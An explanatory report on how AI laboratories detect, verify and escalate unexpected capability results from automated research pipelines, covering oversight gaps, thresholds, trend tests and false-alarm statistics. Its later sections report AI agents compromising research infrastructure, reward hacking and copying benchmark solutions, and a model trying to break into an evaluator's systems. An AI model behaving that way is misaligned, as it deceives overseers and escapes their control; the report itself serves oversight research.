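# Escalating unexpected capability results from automated AI experiments to human decision-makers

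## Automated experiments at AI laboratories and the people responsible for their risks

Companies that develop large AI models learn what those models can do mainly by training a model, testing it, changing something and training again. For most of the field's history people carried out every step. By late 2026 the leading laboratories had handed much of the work to AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that can write and run code, operate other software and work for hours towards a goal. In an *automated research pipeline*, such agents propose, launch, analyse and follow up experiments, and people review only some of the steps. Occasionally an experiment shows an ability that nobody forecast, and the result needs *escalation*, which means passing it to someone with the authority to act on it.

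### How the pipeline works

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it, to improve its output. At intervals, the training software saves a copy of the weights, called a *checkpoint*, which researchers can test, restart from or train further. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a grading program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the model finds a way to score well without doing what the task was meant to require, which is called *reward hacking*. An *evaluation* is a test of a model, usually a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Because a model under test may run its own code, laboratories place it in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to isolate it from the internet and the company's other systems.

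A typical experiment begins with a proposal, such as a new mixture of training data. An agent writes the code, reserves processors, launches the run and watches for crashes. Automated evaluations then score the checkpoints. An agent compares the scores with earlier ones, looks for an explanation and writes a summary, which prompts the next round of proposals. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development (R&D) in much the same way, and notes that automation comes in degrees, from an agent that only suggests hypotheses to teams of agents that run the whole sequence. The choice of the next experiment matters most for escalation, because once agents make that choice themselves, *downstream work* (experiments, training runs or deployments that build on a result) can begin before a person has read the result.

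*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a public experiment in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The human operators supplied hardware, budgets and topics, and were supposed to leave the code and papers to the agents. The agents posted studies to a shared server and reviewed one another's work. Of the first laboratory's 62 agents, 20 posted public corrections to claims they had made but not yet published, often within hours of posting a headline. Such corrections are good practice, but other agents could use a wrong headline in the hours before it was corrected.

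### How far laboratories had automated research by late 2026

In September, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Before June, agent-workdays had been fewer than human workdays. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown. OpenAI judged that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

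Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November OpenAI put the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finish unaided at 46%. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference (running trained models). Laboratories therefore have good reason to let agents monitor training runs, so an agent will often see a surprising score before a person does.

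*When AI builds itself* gives a similar account of Anthropic's own work. The company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. In one project, published that April, agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers recovered roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

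Outside evidence is thinner and mixed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks on internal data and staff interviews for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica also reports that the twofold figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The think tank IFP noted that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August. These findings may conflict partly because the groups had access to different data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards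 Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased internal models.

AI agents are still weak at invention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of processor time.

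### The disagreement over speed

Nobody knows how much further this will go, and the experts who have argued about it most carefully doubt that new data will soon settle it. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, set out four pictures that participants had in mind:

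1. Explosion. Agents take over a growing fraction of research, the boost to productivity climbs from 20% to tenfold and then a thousandfold, and human involvement falls towards zero.
2. Fizzle. Automation spreads just as widely, but each unit of effort yields too little to keep progress compounding, and capabilities level off early.
3. Amdahl's law, after the rule in computing that speeding up some parts of a system leaves the slow parts in charge of the total. Agents write code and run experiments, while tasks they cannot do hold the overall pace to something manageable.
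4. Expanding pie. Progress may be very fast, but it keeps demanding new kinds of human contribution.

People who expect slow progress and people who expect fast progress can both explain away evidence against their view. When a model fumbles with a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress infers that it lacks general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress infers that its software tools are bad and will be fixed within a few months. When a model succeeds, a sceptic can say that the automated tasks were unusually easy to specify and grade. METR's later finding of a doubling is hard to reconcile with the view that automation changes little, but it is compatible with an explosion, an expanding pie, or a plateau that has yet to arrive.

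Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading laboratories. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI R&D with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. The four pictures differ less in what they mean for escalation than in what they mean for the future of the world, because in all of them agents run the experiments and produce more results than people can read.

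### Scores and acts

A *capability result* is any measurement or observation of what a model can do. It is *unexpected* when it falls outside the range someone forecast before the experiment. Unexpected results come in two forms, which need different handling.

An unexpected capability result can be a score far above forecast on a test that somebody chose to run. Anyone can compare the score with the prediction, and the usual question is whether the score is real. The result can also be an act that reveals an ability, such as an agent leaving its sandbox in the middle of an unrelated task. In that case no one set a test or made a forecast, so the evidence is in a log that perhaps nobody planned to read. The act also shows that the model will use the ability, at least under some conditions, and harm may be under way by the time anyone notices.

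OpenAI met something close to each in the summer of 2026. On July 20, it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, in an incident that also reached an outside company, Hugging Face. On August 7, it restricted work on its Astra model because of preliminary evidence that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities. "Critical" is a *capability threshold*, a level of ability that a laboratory defines in advance as requiring stronger safeguards. OpenAI's account of the August decision doesn't describe the form of the evidence or include any earlier forecast, so this case is only a loose example of a surprising score.

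### Who has to hear about it

An unexpected result may have to be passed between several people. On-call staff are engineers who take turns, day and night, answering *pages*, which are alerts that require an immediate reply. They can usually see what is running but may not know whether a score is remarkable. The research lead does know, having set the experiment's forecast or at least its purpose. The staff of an independent risk function assess the dangers of models and report to someone other than the head of research. Executives can commit the whole company, for instance by delaying a release. The board oversees the executives and becomes important when caution would mean giving up something the company's managers badly want.

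This chain should include a *risk owner*, the named person or body accountable for a risk and authorized to decide how to handle it. Each body's powers vary by company. OpenAI states that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems, but does not say which people.

The research team has to be involved, since it knows the experiment best and can often spot a broken test in minutes, but it should not be the only judge. Researchers spend months trying to produce high scores, and a high score is good news for them until it triggers a safeguard that stops their work. They then have a reason to doubt the result in the risk assessment, even though they have a reason to believe it when writing it up. Even honest researchers can be biased in this way, because evidence about capability thresholds tends to be ambiguous enough to allow a convenient reading.

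Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration shows how much room for interpretation a threshold can leave. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company will treat the threshold as met when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had passed the company's early warning threshold. Neither disagreement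 proves that Anthropic was biased, and both were between a company and outsiders, whereas the everyday problem is disagreement between a research team and its own colleagues. But they show that informed people can disagree about whether the same evidence meets a threshold, which is reason enough to want a second reviewer with no stake in the project.

Outsiders alone cannot serve as the second reader. METR accepts no payment for its work, though Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An outside review that takes 11 weeks is also too slow for a result that appeared overnight. The second reader has to work inside the laboratory, with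 full access to the data.

### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues offer the clearest terms for describing how automation affects this chain. In their terms, people have oversight of research to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it. *Oversight demand* is the amount of oversight the research needs, and the *oversight gap* is that amount minus the oversight people actually achieve. *Oversight capacity*, the expertise, staff time and monitoring tools available, is a separate quantity, because a company can have the means to check its experiments and choose not to use them.

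Automation can both narrow and widen the oversight gap. Agents free researchers from routine work, leave far more detailed logs than people do, and can be monitored continuously in ways human employees would not tolerate. But they also run more experiments per hour, and if progress speeds up, each decision carries higher stakes. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the close knowledge of the code that lets them notice something odd. Chan and colleagues add that researchers might spend the time they save on advancing capabilities, which would further raise the demand for oversight.

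At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, a researcher who spends one hour a day on review has, on average, about 25 hours of agent work to cover in that hour. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. Companies also have a motive to relieve such a bottleneck by removing people from the review process. Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressure to push in that direction even where developers dislike the effect, and one professor told Field and colleagues that "the companies will try to remove the humans".

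To track the gap, Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, several of which bear directly on escalation. A laboratory could record how much time its researchers spend on oversight, list the actions that agents may take without human approval, and survey how far AI shapes high-stakes decisions such as whether to start a training run. It could also measure the share of AI-generated work that turns out to be defective, broken down by how closely people had checked it, which would be harder to collect but more informative. Chan and colleagues would worry most about combinations, such as more AI involvement in important decisions together with more defects. None of the fourteen metrics measures how long a surprising result waits before a person reads it.

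### An overnight example

A hypothetical case shows why the delay matters. At 10 p.m., a team's agents launch 200 small training experiments, each with a different recipe of data and settings. One automatic evaluation tests how well a model finds and exploits software flaws, and the team has forecast scores between 20% and 30%. At 2 a.m., a model trained with one of the recipes scores 61%. The agent analysing the batch writes an accurate summary, ranks that recipe first and posts the summary to a shared board. Other agents, instructed to build on the best recipe available, have started 40 follow-up runs by 3:30 a.m., some of them on larger models. No agent has broken a rule, no alert has gone out, and no researcher opens the summary until 8:30 a.m.

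*Response time* runs from when a result appears to when the affected work has stopped. Here it is at least six and a half hours, not counting the time needed to check the score and decide what to do. *Time to harm* runs from when the result appears to when stopping the work can no longer prevent the damage. If the 61% comes from a bug in the scoring code, an alert would have been a *false alarm*, and the laboratory has wasted some processor time overnight. If the score is genuine, and one of the larger models uses that ability to break into the laboratory's own systems at five o'clock, the time to harm was three hours.

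## Deciding which results count as unexpected

The score of 61% in the overnight example was a surprise only because the team had written down an expected range of 20% to 30% before the run. Without that range, it would have been just the best score in the batch. To catch such results, a laboratory needs a rule for what counts as surprising that a program can apply without staff present. The rule has to compare the result with a reference point, which can be a fixed capability threshold, a forecast made for the experiment, or a trend across earlier models.

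### Thresholds, forecasts and trends

Published safety policies rely mainly on fixed thresholds, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one test for that ability, in which novices work through a simulated attack with and without the model's help. Developers set these thresholds before they have a valuable model that exceeds them, which makes the thresholds harder to relax.

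A fixed threshold doesn't measure surprise, though. If the overnight team's threshold for exploiting software flaws were 70%, an unexpected jump from 25% to 61% would raise no alert, but a model that reached 71% as forecast would trigger every safeguard. Thresholds also cover only the dangers that someone thought to list. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic's August 2026 report on its own models left cyber risks out of its core threat models.

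Many thresholds are also too vague for a program to check. Anthropic's policy for managing catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes its thresholds in words and says the company cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed one. Someone has to interpret these thresholds. Mowshowitz expects laboratories to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless.

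A forecast for each experiment can catch a jump at any level of ability, but it is hard to write thousands of good forecasts. If agents write them, they may set ranges so wide that no result ever falls outside, unless the laboratory scores forecasts for narrowness as well as accuracy. Ordinary ranges are also too narrow to serve as alarms, since even a perfectly calibrated 90% range leaves 1,000 of every 10,000 results outside it. An alarm needs a range that ordinary results fall outside perhaps once in 1,000 experiments, and a team needs many thousands of past forecasts to check the calibration of a range that wide. This method also doesn't work for acts, where the closest substitute for a forecast is a list of things that should never happen.

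The third approach is to fit a line through the scores of earlier models and measure how far a new model's score is from it. Nobody has to make a separate prediction for each model, and the line can track general ability. But a laboratory produces few major models a year, so the line has few points, and someone has to choose which models to include, what to measure and where the old trend ended.

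### How well scores can be forecast

Researchers forecast training results with *scaling laws*, equations that are fitted to small training runs and predict the results of larger ones. They usually predict *pretraining loss*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures its errors, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

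Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published his company's loss figures in November. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the exchange, sets loss beside each model's score on Anthropic's general capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for the three Sonnets | 130 |
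| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for the three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for the three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, which is more than a year and a half of progress at the pace Anthropic later measured for its own models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss than o3 but a lower score, so a forecast based on loss alone would have ranked those two models in the wrong order.

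The index averages over many tests. Scores on a single task can be even harder to predict, partly because a model completes many tasks only if it gets every step right. Suppose exploiting a software flaw takes ten steps, each with the same independent chance of success. A model that gets each step right 87% of the time completes the whole task about 25% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task about 60% of the time. A modest, steady improvement in the underlying skill could therefore produce something close to the jump in the overnight example. The jump would still matter, because the model could exploit far more flaws than before.

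Loss can also depart suddenly from its trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict text from the company's own codebase. The logarithmic measure fell by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Within six months, a forecast that extended the old line would have been wrong by about three years of progress at the old pace. The lines are fitted against release dates, so they do not show that a scaling law failed. OpenAI knew its own plans for data and computing, so it may have expected the change.

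When a run uses a familiar training recipe with slightly different data, a team should be able to forecast its scores fairly closely from those of similar runs. The team will have much less evidence to forecast from when agents have changed the reinforcement learning, and large jumps in capability also seem most likely in those experiments. Their forecast ranges have to be wide, so a laboratory may want a person to read the results even when they fall within the range.

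### Anthropic's trend line

Anthropic's test for departures from a trend uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, often shortened to AECI. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), which puts models and benchmarks (standard tests) on one numerical scale. Each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

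1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

When a model's ability equals a test's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A computer finds the values of ability and difficulty that best fit all the known scores. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's method, explains that this lets the company combine internal and public tests and rate a model that has taken only some of them.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days later, and its system card, Anthropic's published description of the model's tests, compares both models with the earlier trend. Anthropic fitted a straight line through the eight models that had made up its frontier, ending with Claude Opus 4.6, and found a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the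 line, within the trend's margin of error, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it.

At the old slope, scores take less than a month to rise 1.0 point and about five months to rise 5.8 points. Mythos Preview was therefore a clear departure from the old trend, but one model isn't enough to tell whether it was a single jump or the start of a lasting change of pace. If the pace had doubled, scores would also have taken about five months to rise 5.8 points above the old line.

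Anthropic's own estimates of the change in slope show that one new model provides little evidence. When Anthropic placed the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. When it placed the bend at Opus 4.6, the next model in the series, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The second estimate depends almost entirely on two models released two months apart. Opus 4.7 added little evidence because it scored below Mythos Preview and so did not move the frontier.

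The line also looks different to people outside the company. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, notes that the charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. A laboratory that ran the trend test only at release would learn of such a departure after its staff and agents had been using the model for weeks or months. METR avoided this problem in its October assessment by dating unreleased models from the day most Anthropic employees could use them.

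### The doubling test

A trend can trigger Anthropic's threshold for automated research. One way to meet the threshold is for the company's rate of progress to double, which Cotra thinks has already happened. The policy measures the doubling against both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and its fastest earlier rate that held for at least three generations of models. The trend must also look likely to bring still greater acceleration. The other way is for models to become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

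"Double" is easy to misread. In Anthropic's example, the company uses three times as much computing to train its models in a normal year, and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these have the effect of a 9-fold increase in computing. At double the rate, one year brings two years' progress. Because this kind of progress multiplies from year to year, the increase is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold.

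The policy also distinguishes faster progress from more productive researchers, and Cotra has estimated how much the two may differ. If computing still grows only 3-fold in the example, algorithms must supply the remaining 27-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, they have to improve at three times their old pace. Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, and the computing grows no faster than before, tripling the pace of discovery takes nine times the labour. Cotra assumes algorithms must improve two to three times as fast, and so estimates that starting a doubling takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra suggests that sustaining it takes about ten times, because the easy ideas run out sooner.

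In the spring, Anthropic estimated that doubling the rate of progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain. By October, its staff reported in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. That speedup is consistent with a doubling under Cotra's estimate but falls far short of one under Anthropic's. Staff surveys therefore cannot serve as a trigger for escalation until people agree on how to convert productivity into progress.

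The choice of baseline also affects which results count as unexpected. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its public index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came around the time that reasoning models appeared. A laboratory that took 2022 to 2024 as normal could have declared a doubling in the rate of progress long before agents ran much research. Anthropic's requirement to use the fastest earlier rate guards against this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several candidate curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration. This check is useful because a line with a bend always fits past scores at least as well as a straight one.

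A sound rule can also respond late. Forethought's research note *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) proposed treating a tripling of the pace of software progress as dangerous and a doubling as the warning sign. The warning would require three years' worth of progress within 18 months, measured every two months, so that a brief run of luck would not trigger it. If the pace doubled overnight, the warning would come only after every month at the old pace had dropped out of the window, 18 months later. If the pace tripled overnight, the warning would take nine months. The note allows a six-month window when AI is very likely the cause, which cuts those delays to six and three months. For sudden changes, it recommends a different check, a set of research tasks that a model would have to complete alone before it could plausibly speed up the work that much.

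### Why the doubling is hard to confirm

METR's October assessment is the most thorough attempt so far to apply this kind of test. Its main analysis found that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). This interval understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed produced a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

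This sensitivity supports the argument in *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) that AI capability has no scale with equal intervals. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody can show that a rise from 130 to 131 on a capability index is as large an improvement as a rise from 160 to 161. A claim that capability is improving "twice as fast" therefore partly reflects how someone constructed the index. This objection weakens any test based on slopes, but it matters less when forecasting one experiment, which only requires predicting the score on a particular test.

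METR was also cautious because the figure for all developers together was lower, at 1.4. This may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have made the later rise look steeper. But the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single leap, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. METR also based its overall judgement on the redacted evidence, and said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

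In Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covered models up to mid-July, such an estimate fell close to a sharp threshold. The public version said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

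No measurement in this field can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a laboratory should decide beforehand how much doubt the trigger allows. METR's October best estimate of 1.9 would not trigger a rule that requires the best estimate to reach two. It would trigger a rule that applies whenever the data cannot exclude a doubling, because the interval extends to 2.8. The second rule will raise more false alarms, but that seems better than missing a real doubling when the first response is only a closer look. Anthropic's phrase "observe or expect" is compatible with either rule.

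Benchmarks are becoming *saturated*, meaning that models score so near the top that the scores barely distinguish them. In the index's formula, a small gain in ability raises the expected score about five times as much at 50% as at 95%. An error of one percentage point in a score near 95% therefore distorts the estimate of ability about five times as much as the same error near 50%. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic was "less confident" than before that it had not reached the doubling threshold, because its best internal benchmarks were barely keeping pace with its models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure in public models.

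When tests saturate, companies turn to the opinions of their staff. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report cited a small internal survey to support its view that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR reviewed that argument and thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse answer options. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in such a small survey. METR accepted the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, based on a version from late April, no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence, but it still asked for more respondents and finer questions.

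The August report also described an unreleased model, known only as Model 2, that Anthropic staff were using heavily. Its results show how an average can hide an important change. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on the capability index, a gap that Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress, so it would hardly have departed from the index's trend line. But on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, whose work is the most likely to speed up AI development, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal tasks and did not try to raise its general scores. Mythos Preview's lead over the newer Mythos 5 also suggests that a few points on the researcher test may be noise. Even so, a laboratory that worries about particular abilities needs a separate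 forecast for each.

### Why training compute is a poor trigger

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is an alternative, but it is a less reliable guide to ability than it used to be. Its advantages are that a laboratory knows it before the run begins and that, unlike a benchmark score, it has no maximum. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that compute was a reasonable guide when the European Union drafted its AI Act, because pretraining then took 90% to 99% of the total. Since then, developers have made large gains with reinforcement learning, synthetic data and training on the output of stronger models.

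Kaplan's December article weakens the case further. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, had set that level as the threshold for companies to report a training run. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the largest models may still have used more.

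Algorithmic progress also makes any fixed compute limit go out of date. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later, and would no longer reach a limit set at 10^26. Compute limits work even less well in an automated pipeline, because agents test new ideas on small models. None of the 200 runs in the overnight example would have come near a compute limit.

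Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss instead would account for better algorithms but not reinforcement learning. Developers could also game it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, jokingly suggest that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was. Loss is still useful for flagging surprises inside a laboratory, where researchers want an accurate forecast and gain nothing by gaming it.

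### False alarms and delay

Because real jumps in capability are rare, even an accurate rule for flagging unexpected results can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a laboratory has good forecasts and a rule that flags 90% of real jumps but only one in 1,000 ordinary results. If its agents run 10,000 experiments a week and two produce real jumps, the rule will flag about 10 of the 9,998 ordinary results and, on average, 1.8 of the real jumps. About 15% of those 11.8 flags will be correct.

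If agents ran 100,000 experiments and still produced only two jumps, fewer than 2% of flags would be real. A stricter rule raises that share but misses more jumps. If ordinary results scatter around their forecasts in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a rule with one false alarm in 1,000 flags anything more than 3.1 standard deviations (the usual unit of scatter) above the forecast. It catches 90% of jumps that average 4.4 standard deviations above the forecast. Tightening the rule to one false alarm in 10,000 raises the threshold to 3.7. With 10,000 experiments a week, this increases the share of flags that are real from 15% to about 60%, but reduces the share of jumps caught from 90% to 74%.

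In practice, a bug in shared scoring code can look like a jump in dozens of experiments at once, so false flags are likely to come in clusters, and extreme errors are likely to be more common than the bell curve implies. The 15% figure is probably optimistic for a new system. Whether reviewers can keep up with the flags is a separate problem.

Testing one result at a time also tends to miss a small, lasting improvement. Statisticians detect these with running tests, the best known of which is the cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Let *x* be the distance of a new result from its forecast, in standard deviations, and let *d* be the size of the shift that the laboratory wants to detect. After each result, the program adds *d* × *x* − *d*²/2 to a running total and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. It raises an alarm when the total passes the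 natural logarithm of *N*, where *N* is the average number of results the laboratory wants between false alarms.

Before any shift, *x* averages zero, so the total tends to fall and keeps returning to zero. After the shift, *x* averages *d*, and the total rises by *d*²/2 per result. The average delay is therefore roughly

ln(N) / (d²/2).

With *N* at 1,000, ln(*N*) is 6.9. Detecting a shift takes about 55 results if the shift is half a standard deviation, about 14 if it is one, and 3 or 4 if it is two. Doubling the size of the shift cuts the delay to a quarter, while making false alarms ten times rarer lengthens it by only a third.

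The time needed to detect a shift depends on how often comparable results arrive. If a team tests one checkpoint an hour, it will notice a shift of one standard deviation after about 14 hours and have a false alarm roughly every six weeks. A laboratory with 100 such series would have about 17 false alarms a week. Major models arrive far less often. Suppose a laboratory finishes one every two months and accepts a false alarm every 20 models, or about once in three years. It would still need six models, a year's worth, to detect a shift of one standard deviation, and about two models to detect a shift of two.

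The overnight jump was much larger than any of these shifts. If the range of 20% to 30% covers two standard deviations on each side of 25%, a score of 61% is about 14 standard deviations above the middle of the range, and a rule checking single results would have flagged it at once. The follow-up runs had started by 3:30 a.m., an hour and a half after the score appeared. A forecast for that experiment could have flagged the score in time, but a trend across models could not.

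## Checking whether a surprising result is real

People who run thousands of experiments learn to distrust unusually good results. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, tests changes by showing them to only some users, and its software alerts the experimenters when a change appears to increase revenue by an unusually large amount. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on such tests, these alerts usually indicate a serious bug, such as software that records the same revenue twice or a broken page that shows only the ads. AI laboratories should expect most of their flagged results to be errors too, even with good forecasts, so someone has to find out quickly which results are real.

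### Where false jumps come from

The most mundane cause is faulty scoring code. Suppose the test in the overnight example has 300 tasks and the model solved 75, or 25%. If a bug drops 177 of the failed tasks from the total, perhaps because they timed out, the score becomes 75 out of 123, or 61%.

The model may also have had the answers, either because the test's tasks were in its training data or because it found the answers during the test. An agent can find answers this way even if the test is newer than the model. In its runs of Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a solution left by accident in a configuration file and agents that downloaded other people's walkthroughs. It confirmed only four solutions copied from the internet, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Later models do this far more often. *The State of Reward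 Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an audit by the software company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a coding benchmark. The AI auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

Reward hacking can also fool a grader that works as its programmers intended. In one CAISI test, GPT-4o had to use a particular software flaw to make a server hang. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the grader accepted the result. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gives an estimate of 11.3 hours if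 cheating counts as failure, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* gives about 270 hours if it counts as success. The scoring rule changed the result by a factor of about 24, which is larger than most real jumps in capability.

Cheating makes a score worthless, but the cheating itself can be an unexpected capability result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes one case in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. A setup error had made a hacking task impossible, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. If the overnight model reached 61% by breaking into the grading program, the laboratory should discard the score and escalate the break-in.

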